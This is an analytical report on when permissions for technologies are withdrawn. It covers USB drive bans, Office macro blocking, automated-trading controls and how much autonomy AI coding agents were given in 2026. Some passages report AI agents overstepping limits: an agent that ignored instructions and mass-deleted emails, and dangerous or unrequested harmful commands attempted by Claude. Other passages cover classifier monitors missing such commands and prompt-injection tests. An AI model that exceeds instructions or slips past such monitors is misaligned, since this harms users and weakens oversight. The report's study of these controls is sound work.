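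These lists therefore can't show what share of companies imposed a ban, and they may also distort the median. The 30-month median is too long if companies quietly approved a tool for a few departments before announcing a large rollout, and too short if many others still block chatbots without saying so. The problem may be worse for OpenClaw because, if Lin is right about IT departments, most companies that ban it have never announced the ban and are unlikely to announce its end.

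## USB drives and Office macros: two permissions that were withdrawn

USB drives and Office macros had been part of ordinary work for years before anyone restricted them, unlike ChatGPT at many of the companies that banned it. The US Defense Department banned removable drives in November 2008, after malware on them spread into its classified networks. In 2022 Microsoft began blocking macros (small programs stored inside documents) in files from the internet. Both restrictions eventually allowed exceptions, so whether they count as reversals depends on which permission a forecaster is tracking.

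### How agent.btz spread

The US military keeps its secret network, SIPRNet, apart from the public internet. *Cyber-intruder sparks massive federal response* (Nakashima, 2011) reports that in October 2008 analysts at the National Security Agency noticed a program on SIPRNet trying to contact its creator. The program, agent.btz, had also reached the network that carries top-secret intelligence.

Agent.btz was a worm, a program that copies itself between computers, and it spread on thumb drives. Officials thought that someone in Afghanistan had probably used a drive at an internet café and then plugged it into a classified machine. The autorun feature in Windows could start a program on a drive without the user opening anything. Each infected computer then copied the worm onto any drive plugged into it. Investigators collected thousands of drives, many of them infected, but never identified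 the first one.

Pentagon officials considered this the most serious breach ever of the military's classified systems, and Deputy Defense Secretary William Lynn blamed a foreign intelligence service. *Insiders Doubt 2008 Pentagon Hack Was Foreign Spy Attack* (Shachtman, 2010) reported that some of the people who had worked on the cleanup were not convinced a foreign service was responsible. The security firm Symantec had rated the worm's family a very low risk in 2007, and officials told Nakashima there was no evidence that secret documents had reached an enemy. Like Samsung when it banned chatbots, the department was responding partly to a harm that might have happened, although the infection itself was real and widespread.

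### What the drive ban cost

On November 14, 2008, US Strategic Command, which was then responsible for defending military networks, banned removable storage on both the classified SIPRNet and the unclassified network. Nextgov's *Defense bans use of removable storage devices* (2008) reported that one large command set out to disable USB ports that night and told staff that the ban applied even if their ports still worked. The Naval Postgraduate School's version of the ban covered phones, cameras and digital picture frames.

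Many office workers could use email or CDs instead, but the ban was much harder on troops in the field, who used drives to download combat imagery and share reports, and on ships, where slow connections made drives a practical way to deliver software patches. Robert Carey, the Navy's chief information officer, wrote in October 2009 that drives were too useful to ban for long, according to Route Fifty's *DOD lifts ban on USB drives* (2010). Ferrero's *Flash media ban still in effect, cyber defense group softens mission impact* describes a workaround for Air Force photographers, whose cameras stored pictures on banned memory cards. They had to load the pictures onto a computer with no network connection, burn them to a CD, and take the CD to a networked machine.

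Some people ignored the ban. Users at the Air Force District of Washington kept plugging devices in even though they were shown a reminder every day. The District then started disabling any computer in which someone used one, according to *Using unauthorized portable media now carries penalties* (Valentine, 2009).

### The limited return of 2010

The rate of new infections fell in early 2009, though the whole cleanup took nearly 14 months. On February 12, 2010, Strategic Command allowed drives again for essential operations. Staff could use only drives that the government had bought and inventoried, and they had to scan them for malicious software. Garamone (2010), in *Military officials ease thumb drive, flash media bans*, reported that units in Afghanistan and Iraq would get priority, and that the department would audit random users and drives. Kenyon, in *Permission Granted for Some Removable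 Media*, adds that users first had to exhaust every other way of transferring the data.

Several news outlets reported that the ban was over. In June, U.S. Strategic Command objected in its *Federal Times clarification* (2010) that its order "was not a repeal of the previous ban."

Strategic Command's officials said that new scanning methods had made the drives' return possible, but one of its own specialists said in *Hackers, Troops Rejoice* (Shachtman, 2010) that not much had changed and that the command lacked the support to enforce a ban indefinitely. Both explanations could be true. In 2008 the command could not tell which drives were safe, and its chief, General Kevin Chilton, later said he had waited over a month without learning how many computers the military had. By 2010 compliant computers could automatically reject unapproved drives, so the command could permit some drives without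 permitting all of them.

Each service could also keep the ban, and the Air Force did so for years. In August 2013, it still prohibited flash drives unless a security officer approved them, but it allowed external hard drives with spinning disks, according to *Using USB devices on base computers big no-no* (Mitchell, 2013). An offender at Luke Air Force Base in Arizona lost network access until he retook a training course. Even so, Air Force personnel plugged in unapproved devices every day.

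In November 2010 the new US Cyber Command added a stricter rule for SIPRNet, ordering every organization to disable copying to removable media by default, this time to keep insiders from taking secrets out. U.S. Army Information Technology Agency's *Protection of Classified Information on DoD SIPRNet* (2010) shows that the order also covered CDs and DVDs, although the Air Force had recommended CDs as a substitute for flash drives. The order stated that it could delay missions and that violators could face court-martial, CBS News reported. According to STIG Viewer's *Classified Reproduction* (2026), the rule was still in the department's security checklist in June 2026, with exceptions for people an official has specifically approved.

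### Why Microsoft tolerated risky macros

An accountant might use a macro to pull figures into a monthly spreadsheet. But Ducklin's *Office macro security* explains that a macro can do almost anything an ordinary program can, and that criminals have used macros to install malicious software since the 1990s. Microsoft took more than twenty years to block macros in files from the internet by default.

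For much of that time, Microsoft relied on warning users that a document contained macros, but they could click a button to run them. Criminals therefore wrote documents that told the reader which button to press, often with an arrow, according to Sophos' *That didn't last*. Microsoft also gave administrators a setting that blocked macros in files from the internet, but left it off by default. A small business without an administrator had to find and change the setting by hand.

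A stronger default would have annoyed customers who used macros, and they would have known to blame Microsoft. Attack victims had usually clicked the button to enable macros themselves. This difference in blame probably helped the old default survive, though by 2022 the harm was hard to overlook. IT Brew's *After some block and forth, Microsoft stops Office macros by default* (2022) reported the security company Expel's finding that macro-enabled Word documents and zipped scripts had started 82% of the incidents it classed as leading toward ransomware early that year. The figure combines the two methods, so the share due to macros alone is unknown.

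### The macro block of 2022

Microsoft announced the block on February 7, 2022, and started releasing it to users of a preview version on April 12. The block relies on a label that Windows attaches to files from the internet. When someone opens a labeled file, Office runs its macros if the file is in a folder the company trusts, if a trusted publisher has digitally signed it, or if a company policy or the user's earlier approval of the file allows them. Otherwise, Office shows a warning with no button to run the macros. A user can still remove the label in the file's properties, but it takes several deliberate steps.

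On July 6 a Microsoft employee said the company had started to undo the change "based on feedback received," according to The Hacker News (2022). Ducklin attributes many of the complaints to organizations that shared documents through cloud services they had not marked as trusted. One commenter on Microsoft's announcement, whose business made Excel reports for clients, said he heard from them about the problem daily.

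Microsoft said on July 20 that it would resume releasing the block, and did so a week later. The improvement it announced was clearer instructions for users and administrators. Versions of Office that update less often, which many businesses use, received the block in October 2022 and January 2023, according to Microsoft's *Macros from the internet are blocked by default in Office*.

Complaints delayed Microsoft by only about three weeks, compared with eleven months for Snowflake's login rules. One likely reason is that Snowflake's customers had to rewrite programs, while an Office customer could keep a useful macro by moving the file to a trusted folder.

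Companies could already turn on the block before it became the default. Afterward, those that wanted the old behavior had to turn it off. Microsoft could therefore withdraw a permission from millions of people without persuading each employer or forbidding any employer to restore it. Suppliers of AI agents have the same power over their products' defaults. The figures on attacks do not show how many employers restored the old behavior, so the default's effect inside companies is less certain than the change in the software.

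### Whether attackers simply moved elsewhere

*How Threat Actors Are Adapting to a Post-Macro World*, by the email security company Proofpoint, reports that criminals' use of macro attachments fell by about 66% between October 2021 and June 2022, measured in campaigns, or groups of related malicious messages. Computer Weekly reported that campaigns using the type of macro covered by Microsoft's February announcement fell from just under 70 to about 21. Most business versions of Office did not yet have the block, so many criminals seem to have reacted to the announcement itself.

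The criminals also found other methods, and over the same months campaigns using compressed files, disk images and Windows shortcuts rose by nearly 175%. Ireland's cybersecurity agency likewise described a significant change in tactics that Microsoft had forced (NCSC Ireland, 2022). In early 2023 several groups turned to files from OneNote, Microsoft's note-taking program. IBM saw very little of this after March, probably because Microsoft blocked dangerous attachments in OneNote that April. If IBM is right, the criminals again changed methods before the block was fully in place.

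The objection that total risk did not fall is therefore serious, and these figures can't refute it. Proofpoint's percentages imply a fall in total campaigns only if, at the start, there were fewer than about 38 campaigns of the newer kind for every 100 with macros, and if no campaign used both. Even a fall in campaigns would not prove that fewer companies were attacked. The best evidence of a benefit is indirect. Proofpoint's *Crime Finds a Way* says that the block forced criminals at every level to change how they worked, which must have taken time and deprived them of some reliable methods. But Proofpoint sells protection against the new methods, and it did not measure what the change saved victims.

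The drive ban is no easier to judge. Infections declined while it was in force, but the military was also cleaning its computers and adding new defenses. Shachtman pointed out that turning off autorun was another way to contain the worm, and it would have inconvenienced troops much less.

Still, Microsoft did not bring back the old button after criminals had moved on, and doing so would have encouraged them to return. An organization can keep a restriction for years without knowing whether it reduced total harm. The objection therefore bears more on whether a withdrawal was worthwhile than on whether it will last.

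### What made withdrawal possible

Strategic Command could give orders to the whole military, and Microsoft could change the default for every customer, whereas a campaign against OpenClaw would have to wait for thousands of separate decisions. But authority alone was not enough to make a complete ban last. Military users disobeyed orders despite facing penalties, and some had work they could not easily do another way.

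The link between the permission and the harm was also unusually easy to see. Investigators could hold an infected drive, and security companies could count malicious documents. The misuse of access tokens in the Drift thefts was much harder to see.

Much of the remaining variation is explained by how much the restrictions inconvenienced most users and how good the substitutes were. Most people rarely need to run a macro from a stranger's file, and those who do can use trusted folders and signatures. Troops in Afghanistan had the worst substitutes for USB drives and were among the first allowed to use them again. Strategic Command's deputy commander expected some other units not to resume using drives because they had learned to manage without them. The Air Force's long ban fits this pattern, although the Air Force may also have been more cautious or slower to write new rules.

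### Classifying the two withdrawals

| Permission | What happened | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Any use of flash drives on Defense Department computers | Banned for 15 months, then allowed as a last resort | Pause, then added conditions |
| Routine use of flash drives in the Air Force | Banned from 2008 until at least August 2013 | Reversal |
| Copying from SIPRNet to removable media without special approval | Disabled by default from late 2010 to at least June 2026 | Reversal |
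| Running macros in internet files with one click | Blocked by default from 2022 | Reversal |
| Using Office macros at all | Still allowed, with checks on where a file came from | Added condition |

In a count of whole technologies, the drive ban is best classified as a pause followed by added conditions, and the macro block as an added condition. Calling the ban a pause is generous, because DoD restored only exceptional use, and someone who used a thumb drive every day in 2007 would reasonably say that the permission never came back. DoD's 2026 training material, *Removable Media and Mobile Devices*, still allows flash drives only when operationally necessary and prohibits personal ones.

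## Automated trading: authority kept within enforced limits

In automated trading, software decides when to buy or sell and sends the orders to a market without a person checking each one. It is the closest precedent for AI agents because firms let programs commit large sums faster than anyone could intervene. After two major failures, in 2010 and 2012, US regulators required automatic limits rather than a return to human approval of orders, and automated trading continued.

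### How programs came to send orders unchecked

The SEC's *Concept Release on Equity Market Structure* (2010) reports that the New York Stock Exchange's share of trading volume in its listed stocks fell from about 79% in January 2005 to about 25% in October 2009. At the start of that period, people on the exchange's trading floor still handled many orders, while rival venues matched orders by computer. The SEC had helped those rivals by ending a protection for prices quoted by hand.

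A trading firm that was not a member of an exchange could send orders there only under a broker's identifying code. Normally the orders went through the broker's systems, which could reject them. Under "naked" access, the broker lent the firm its code, and the firm's program sent orders straight to the exchange. The SEC (2010) noted that the broker was still legally responsible for those trades, though in some cases it had only the firm's assurance that suitable controls existed.

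Skipping the broker's checks saved microseconds, which mattered to high-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second. The consultancy Aite Group estimated that naked access accounted for 9% of US stock trading in 2005 and 38% in 2009, according to a Reuters report quoted in Crossing Wall Street's *“Naked Access” now 38% of U.S. Trading* (2009). According to figures cited by SEC commissioner Elisse Walter, a further 12% went through a broker's filters. So about three quarters of the volume that customers sent under a broker's code bypassed the broker's checks.

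On January 13, 2010, almost four months before the flash crash, the SEC proposed to end naked access. Its chairman, Mary Schapiro, warned that a mistaken order could endanger a broker "within mere minutes or seconds."

### The flash crash of May 6, 2010

US stock prices were already falling that afternoon because of worries about Greek debt. At 2:32 p.m. a mutual fund company started a program to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts worth about $4.1 billion. E-minis are futures that track the S&P 500 stock index. According to the joint findings of the two regulators' staffs, listed in the CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*, the program aimed to sell 9% of the volume traded in the previous minute, regardless of price or time. The same company had once taken more than five hours to sell that many contracts.

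High-frequency traders bought some of the contracts and quickly resold them, often to one another. In the 14 seconds before 2:45:27, they traded more than 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their holdings. Their trading raised the volume, so the fund's program sold faster.

At 2:45:28 the exchange's software paused trading in the E-mini for five seconds, and the price then began to recover. CME Group (2010), which runs the exchange, credited the pause with giving buyers time to return. The company had an interest in praising its own safeguard, but the timing supports its explanation.

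Many individual stocks were still falling. The Dow Jones Industrial Average was down 998.5 points, or about 9%, at its lowest, then regained much of the loss within minutes. More than 20,000 trades took place at prices at least 60% away from those of a few minutes earlier, some at a penny a share. After the market closed, the exchanges agreed to cancel those trades.

In a survey the following month, over 80% of US retail advisers blamed the crash on "overreliance on computer systems and high-frequency trading." *The Flash Crash*, a study of the exchange's detailed trading records, found that high-frequency traders did not cause the crash and traded much as they had on the previous three days. The 16 accounts it classified as high-frequency traders made almost a third of the day's trades but rarely held more than about 3,000 contracts at once, so they could not have absorbed a sale of 75,000.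 They may still have made the crash worse.

The fund's program followed its owner's instructions. A limit designed to catch mistaken orders might well have allowed every order the program placed, because the harm came from the orders' combined effect on other traders' programs.

### Knight Capital's loss of August 1, 2012

Knight Capital, a broker, handled about 10% of all trading in US-listed stocks. The SEC reconstructed its failure in detail in *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013). In July 2012 Knight was preparing for a new New York Stock Exchange program for small investors' orders, so it wrote new code for its order router, the software that splits a customer's "parent" order into smaller "child" orders and sends them to different markets.

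The new code reused a flag, a yes-or-no setting inside each order, that had once activated a function called Power Peg. Knight had stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but had left it on its servers. Power Peg originally counted the shares it had bought or sold and stopped when the parent order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved that counter to another part of the software without testing whether Power Peg still worked.

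Knight began installing the new code on July 27. A technician missed one of the eight servers, and the firm had no written procedure requiring a colleague to check. From about 8:01 a.m. on August 1, an internal system sent staff 97 emails containing the error "Power Peg disabled." Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and nobody acted on them.

When the market opened at 9:30, seven servers handled the orders correctly. On the eighth, the reused flag activated Power Peg, which no longer stopped when an order was complete. If a customer wanted 100 shares, Power Peg could keep buying long after it had bought 100. Staff then tried to fix the fault by removing the new code from the other seven servers, which caused the flag to activate Power Peg there too.

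Knight's malfunctioning system turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks in about 45 minutes. Knight bought about $3.5 billion of shares it did not want and sold about $3.15 billion of shares it did not own. It lost more than $460 million.

Human monitoring at Knight could reveal a problem but could not stop the orders. Senior staff saw a large position building up when the market opened in an account with a $2 million limit, but the limit was not connected to the software that sent orders. The monitoring screen did not display the limits or raise an alarm, and it fell behind when trading was heavy.

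Knight had also had a warning in October 2011, when it lost nearly $7.5 million after one of its trading desks accidentally used test data in the live market. It fixed that system without considering whether others could send mistaken orders. Graduated autonomy implies a similarly narrow response, and Knight's experience suggests that such a response can leave the same weakness in other systems.

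The Los Angeles Times' *Knight Capital’s massive trading error results in $12-million SEC fine* (2013) reported that the loss pushed Knight to the edge of bankruptcy. Investors rescued the company with $400 million within days. In July 2013 it merged with Getco, a high-frequency trading firm, so it did not give up automated trading even after the loss.

### The market access rule

The order of events matters, because it is easy to assume that each rule answered the disaster people remember best.

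| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| January 2010 | SEC proposes the market access rule |
| May 2010 | Flash crash |
| June 2010 | Trial pauses begin for individual stocks |
| November 2010 | SEC adopts the market access rule |
| July and November 2011 | Brokers must comply, in two stages |
| August 2012 | Knight's loss |
| April 2013 | Price bands begin to replace the trial pauses |
| November 2014 | SEC adopts Regulation SCI |

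Markets Media wrote that the flash crash sped up adoption of the market access rule, which is plausible. Knight's loss could not have prompted the rule, which already applied to Knight at the time.

Rule 15c3-5 requires brokers to check orders automatically before they reach a market. Suppose a broker gives a hedge fund a limit of $10 million. The fund's program has already used $9.8 million and sends an order for another $500,000. The broker's software must reject the order, even if the fund's managers want the trade. It must also block orders whose price or size looks like a mistake, and orders that appear to be duplicates. The broker needs a similar limit on its own trading.

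These controls must be under the broker's "direct and exclusive control," with narrow exceptions for sharing some of them with another broker. So the fund can't raise its own limit or turn off the check. The broker must review its controls regularly, and its chief executive must certify them every year.

In 2010, *Equity Trading in the 21st Century*, a paper Knight had commissioned from independent authors, supported the SEC's proposal for the rule. Knight reviewed its compliance before the first deadline and concluded that it complied, but it did not consider what would happen if the order router malfunctioned. In October 2013 Knight agreed to pay $12 million in the SEC's first enforcement action under the rule. The fine was less than 3% of the loss, so the loss was probably the stronger warning to other brokers.

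The checks slowed orders down. In *Unfiltered market access and liquidity*, Chakrabarty, Jain and colleagues (2021) found that the delay from the second stage of the rule drove some speed-dependent strategies out of the market. But it also gave other traders more time to update their prices before faster programs could exploit them, and the cost of trading fell. A security control can therefore slow a technology down without making it less useful to everyone.

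The rule reversed brokers' permission to offer naked access, which had let customers trade unchecked. The SEC's *Federal Register 60-Day Notice* (2025) indicates that the rule was still in force 14 years later. Automated trading as a whole was still allowed, but with an added condition.

### Price bands and Regulation SCI

The market access rule limits each broker separately, so it offers little protection against a crash in which every firm stays within its limits. The SEC approved trading pauses in individual stocks to guard against such crashes. Under the first version, exchanges stopped trading in certain stocks and funds after their prices moved at least 10% in five minutes. Its replacement, Limit Up-Limit Down, prevents trades outside a band around a stock's average price over the previous five minutes. The band is usually 5% on either side for large companies and 10% for smaller ones.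 If the price stays at the edge of the band for 15 seconds, trading in that stock stops for five minutes, which gives people time to find out what is happening.

Price bands would have helped Knight less, because a firm can lose a great deal of money while prices stay within the bands. The SEC linked Knight's orders to price moves of more than 5% in only 75 of the 154 stocks, and some of those moves may have been gradual.

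Regulation SCI (Systems Compliance and Integrity) covers the technology of exchanges, clearing houses and some other trading venues. These organizations must test their systems, maintain backups and report serious failures to the SEC. The SEC proposed the regulation in March 2013, five months before an overloaded data system stopped trading on the Nasdaq exchange for about three hours. It does not cover ordinary brokers such as Knight. In 2023 the SEC proposed extending it to the largest brokers, but withdrew the proposal in 2025.

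Futures regulators retreated further. The CFTC's *Regulation Automated Trading* (2016) revised the previous year's proposal for risk controls and other safeguards on automated trading, but the CFTC abandoned the plan in 2020 and adopted broader principles that make exchanges responsible for preventing, detecting and mitigating disruptions. A proposal made after an incident therefore does not reliably predict the final rule.

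### Whether trading became less automated

If the two failures had made firms distrust their programs, the automated share of trading should have fallen. *Automated Trading in Futures Markets* (Haynes and Roberts, 2019) measured that share over two successive two-year periods, using CME transaction records.

| Type of future | Automated share of volume, 2014–16 | Automated share of volume, 2016–18 |
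|---|---|---|
| Foreign exchange | 82.7% | 84.4% |
| Stock indexes | 71.6% | 73.7% |
| Interest rates | 66.8% | 71.2% |
| Metals | 54.1% | 67.6% |
| Energy | 57.5% | 66.5% |
| Agriculture | 48.5% | 55.5% |

One exception was a popular contract on the Nasdaq 100 stock index, whose automated share fell even as its total volume rose. Gizmodo's *The Vast Majority of All Futures Trading Is Now Automated* described another CFTC study that found higher levels of automation, with only livestock below 70%. Haynes and Roberts included trades made off the electronic platform, which may explain part of the difference.

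These figures begin after Knight's loss, so they can't rule out a brief retreat in 2010 or 2012. The evidence for stocks is even weaker. In 2010 the SEC cited an estimate that high-frequency trading made up more than half of US volume, and estimates from the middle of the decade were still around half. These estimates also cover only one kind of automated trading. A later SEC staff report, excerpted in Regulatory Compliance Watch's *SEC Report on Algorithmic Trading*, called the use of algorithms "pervasive." Together, this evidence makes a lasting return to manual trading very unlikely.

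Trading programs gained autonomy in one respect, since a growing share of futures orders reached the market without a person approving them. In the stock market, however, the programs became more limited in what they could do, because a broker's software could now refuse orders that they would once have sent directly.

### Which limits would work for AI agents

The market access rule put the limit in software that the trading program could not change and made another company responsible for it. That placement is the most useful precedent for AI agents. If a separate program had capped deletions at 20 emails an hour, OpenClaw could have done much less damage when it ignored Summer Yue's instructions.

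But stock orders are unusually easy to check. Each one specifies a stock, a quantity and usually a price, and software can add up thousands of them to get a total in dollars. An AI agent might answer a customer, edit a contract and change a database in the same hour, and no common unit measures the risk of all three. A limit of 100 emails a day would stop a flood of messages but not a single email that sends a confidential contract to a competitor. Catching that email requires understanding its contents. A second AI model could review it, but that model might make the same mistake as the first agent or follow the same hidden instructions.

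Companies can count some of what agents do, such as the money they spend, the records they delete and the servers they restart. The SEC faulted Knight for not comparing the orders leaving its router with those entering it. A company could use a similar comparison to stop an agent that changes 40,000 customer records when asked to correct three. Hard limits are therefore a more realistic substitute for human approval when agents issue refunds or restart servers than when they write emails or legal documents.

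Brokers also had a legal duty to enforce the limits, and every order had to pass through a broker or another regulated firm to reach the exchange. An agent working inside a company's own systems may never pass through such a checkpoint. The company or its software suppliers can build one, but the company would also have to route the agent's actions through it and remove any credentials that let the agent bypass it.

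## What companies let AI agents do in 2026

The best evidence of how much freedom people give AI agents is Anthropic's usage records for Claude Code, its coding agent, which can read files, edit code and run commands on a programmer's computer. Until August 2026, Claude Code required approval for each edit or command by default, but users could turn this off, and the records show how often they did. Surveys cover many more companies and kinds of work, but they mostly report what managers believe is happening or say they would accept.

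### What Claude Code's users did

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analyzed millions of interactions. The researchers could follow whole sessions in Claude Code. For agents that other companies had built on Claude, they could see individual actions but could not link them into sessions. Privacy rules kept the researchers from reading the material, so they had Claude classify it.

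People with fewer than 50 sessions used full auto-approve, in which the agent never stops to ask for approval, about 20% of the time. By 750 sessions, the figure was over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. (A turn lasts from when Claude starts working until it finishes, asks a question or the user stops it.)

The median turn stayed near 45 seconds, but the longest turns got longer. In the autumn of 2025, one turn in a thousand lasted more than about 25 minutes. By early January 2026, one in a thousand lasted more than 45 minutes. The increase was gradual and didn't jump when Anthropic released new models, so Anthropic concluded that its models could already handle more autonomy than users gave them. A forecast that extended the autumn trend would have been wrong after mid-January, when the longest turns became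 somewhat shorter, perhaps because the number of users doubled and people went back from holiday projects to more tightly defined work.

Among the agents that other companies had built, 80% of actions came from an agent with at least one apparent safeguard, such as restricted permissions or human approval. A person seemed to be involved in 73% of actions, which Anthropic considers an upper bound because Claude sometimes wrongly classified actions as having human involvement. Only 0.8% of actions looked irreversible, but that is about 8,000 in a sample of nearly a million. People had some part in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on the most complex.

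A later study, Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), covered about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. On average, people made about 70% of the decisions about what to do but 20% of the decisions about how to do it. Claude took about five actions per instruction from a novice and about twelve per instruction from an expert. Over the seven months, the share of sessions devoted to operating software, which includes deploying and monitoring it, rose from 14% to 21%. Mistakes in that work are more likely to affect systems that other people are using.

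### Earned trust or declining care

Anthropic attributes the rise in auto-approve to users changing how they supervise as they gain experience. They start by approving each step and later let the agent work, stepping in when something goes wrong. The higher rate of interruptions fits this explanation. Figures from Anthropic's own staff are also consistent with it. Between August and December 2025, the success rate on their hardest tasks doubled while their interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session.

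But users may have become less careful. Users who no longer approve each step have to interrupt to make a correction, so more interruptions don't necessarily mean closer attention. They most often interrupted to supply missing context or corrections (32%) or because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much (17%). Some of those corrections may have stopped a harmful command, but most interruptions seem to have been meant to get the work done.

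The comparison also involves different kinds of people. The users in the auto-approve figures had all signed up after September 19, 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by the time of the study in February averaged about five a day. Such heavy users may have wanted fewer prompts from the start. The data therefore can't show whether auto-approval reflects trust or carelessness, the same problem Weber and Taneja identified in reviewers who make few corrections.

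### Approval fatigue and auto mode

Approval fatigue is the tendency to stop reading requests after seeing many of them. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users accepted 93% of permission prompts, and Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) put the figure at 97% by August 2026. A careful reviewer would also approve most requests, because most commands are harmless. But the same users rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented for approval, so they were willing to refuse when they had something substantial to judge.

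Many users turned off some or all approval prompts themselves. By June 2026, about half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule allowing certain commands without approval, and many of these rules were broad enough to let Claude run almost any program. A quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips all permission checks. An employer that relied on the default settings may have believed that its programmers approved every command when many did not.

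Auto mode replaces most of these prompts with an automated check. If a programmer asks Claude to "clean up old branches," meaning outdated working copies of the code, Claude can read files and edit the project without any check. But before it can delete branches from the team's shared server, a second AI model, called a classifier, checks the command. The classifier receives the programmer's messages and Claude's commands but not Claude's explanations, so those explanations can't affect its decision. It blocks the deletion because the vague request may have covered only the programmer's own copies. Claude then looks for a safer way to do the job. If the classifier blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the programmer for permission.

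The classifier is outside the program it controls, like the checks under the market access rule for brokers, but it has to infer what the user meant rather than compare an order with a number. In early tests, it blocked 0.4% of ordinary actions but missed 17% of 52 dangerous ones that Claude had attempted in real sessions at Anthropic. With so few cases, the true miss rate could be between about 9% and 30%. Anthropic warned that auto mode was no substitute for careful human review of high-stakes infrastructure.

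The company later compared the classifier with typical human reviewers. It hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Fatigue may explain the decline, but testers who click quickly are also more likely to reach 50 prompts.

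The testers were not working on their own code and had little to lose, so the experiment probably understates how carefully people review commands that could damage their employer's systems. Anthropic's data from real use are consistent with the experiment's results but are not conclusive either. Among sessions that its safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a serious harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users chose the mode themselves, and some may have kept manual approval for their riskiest work.

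In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, Willison (2026) agreed that auto mode was better than constant requests for approval, but noted that it still let through 11% of the dangerous commands. In tests that Anthropic had commissioned, none of 72 prompt injection attacks, each tried ten times, succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode, but Willison wanted independent confirmation. He doubted that any version of auto mode could stop a malicious software package whose instructions make it look like a normal part of testing the code.

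On August 14, 2026, Anthropic began making auto mode the default for new sessions on its individual and Team plans. Large organizations on its Enterprise plan could still choose, and Anthropic planned to change their default within about a month. In late October, Anthropic announced the same change for most of its other apps and was still promising to email Enterprise administrators before their default changed.

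The new default loosens permissions for people who had been approving each command, because an AI model now does the checking instead of a person, but it adds a check for people who had been skipping them all. Anthropic can therefore greatly increase the number of actions that no person approves, and possibly reduce harm, without any employer deciding to trust agents more.

### What practitioners refuse to hand over

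*Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) asked software practitioners what limits they set on AI agents. The researchers interviewed 18 practitioners between June and August 2026, then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. They recruited partly through professional contacts and Reddit, so people with strong opinions about agents may be overrepresented.

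Of the 107 respondents, 98% were more willing to grant an agent read-only access than other kinds, and more than 80% were more willing to grant access when the agent worked in an isolated environment. Respondents most often ruled out access to secrets and control of the machine. Sixty-two percent would never give an agent sensitive data, 59% would never let it access email or other personal information, and 56% would never give it administrator rights. Only 23% ruled out deletion entirely, though 69% were less willing to allow it. One interviewee relied on backups to recover from a bad deletion, but there is no equivalent remedy for a leaked password or contract.

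Their answers support both explanations for the rise in auto-approve. About a third said they had become less careful about requests over time, and about a third said they paid less attention after an agent had proved reliable. The same person could say both. Fewer than half said they read requests carefully, and 21% said they approved by default. One interviewee described deciding "I'm not going to read anything" when they had three hours to deliver something.

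Salerno and colleagues therefore warn against treating repeated approval as a sign of what the user wants. This is a problem for Microsoft's advice to let an agent act alone on whatever reviewers consistently approve. If reviewers were tired or in a hurry, the organization would give agents the most freedom on actions that nobody had really checked.

Some companies give agents a lot of freedom in coding but restrict other actions. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) describes three of Anthropic's customers. An engineer at Nuro, which develops self-driving technology, uses auto mode for all his coding and once left an agent working from 10 p.m. to 5 a.m. But when Claude reviews colleagues' code for him, he reads each review before it goes out. An engineer at the software company Gusto checks every action when Claude is working on live infrastructure. At Garner Health, a manager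 configured auto mode so that it would not approve emails or Slack messages. By contrast, Microsoft's agent in review mode can send an email by itself but needs approval to restart a server. Anthropic chose the three customers to promote auto mode, so their limits may not be typical.

Practice also varies by industry. For *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (2026), Bosch, Kazman and colleagues interviewed 18 senior practitioners in March and April 2026. A retail bank's policy required a person to approve the AI's suggestions. An architect of driver-assistance systems said his field had no methods for showing that AI could meet his target of one failure in 100 million hours. But a respondent in defense surveillance would let agents try a hundred times as long as they reached an acceptable answer quickly. In one government ministry, 94% of staff used generative AI every day while officials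 were still writing the policies for it.

These interviews usually included one person per industry, so they can't establish what is normal in banking or defense. But the answers seem to depend heavily on how soon someone would notice a mistake and how much damage it would do. That would help explain why programmers were first to loosen permissions, since they can test code before anyone relies on it. Software engineering accounted for nearly half of the actions in Anthropic's sample of other companies' agents, and no other field made up more than a few percent.

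### What the company surveys found

In four surveys from the second half of 2026, companies answered questions about AI that acts without approval. Coverage of the surveys includes their publication dates but not when the companies responded, so some may have answered before that summer's agent incidents.

Illumio, which sells network security software, surveyed 1,100 IT and security decision-makers in ten markets. *AI agent permissions are outrunning security* (Zorz, 2026) reports that 70% said AI was now making decisions or taking actions that a person would have had to approve a year earlier. The question did not specify how important those decisions or actions had to be, so a respondent whose company let AI close spam reports could have said yes.

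Far fewer were comfortable with specific actions. Lagonsin (2026), in *Illumio warns AI authority is outpacing security controls*, reported that 32% would let AI run security investigations without human review, 29% would let it deploy code changes without supervision, and 26% would let it grant or revoke access. Zorz describes deploying code changes as changing a production environment, meaning the live systems a business depends on. Although 84% of respondents said they could see how AI accessed their systems, only 49% could see and audit every action an agent took. 62% agreed that they had deployed AI tools before setting up the right safeguards, as companies had done with the cloud.

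Caylent, a consulting firm that helps companies use Amazon's cloud and Anthropic's models, commissioned a survey of 200 senior leaders at American and Canadian organizations with at least 1,000 employees. Caylent (2026) announced in August that 59.5% were already running agents autonomously in production. RCPmag's *Enterprise AI Agents Move Into Production, Putting Guardrails in the Spotlight* divides this total into 36% who ran them "within defined guardrails" and 23.5% who had deployed them broadly. Every respondent was at least exploring agents, so the survey excluded companies that had decided against them.

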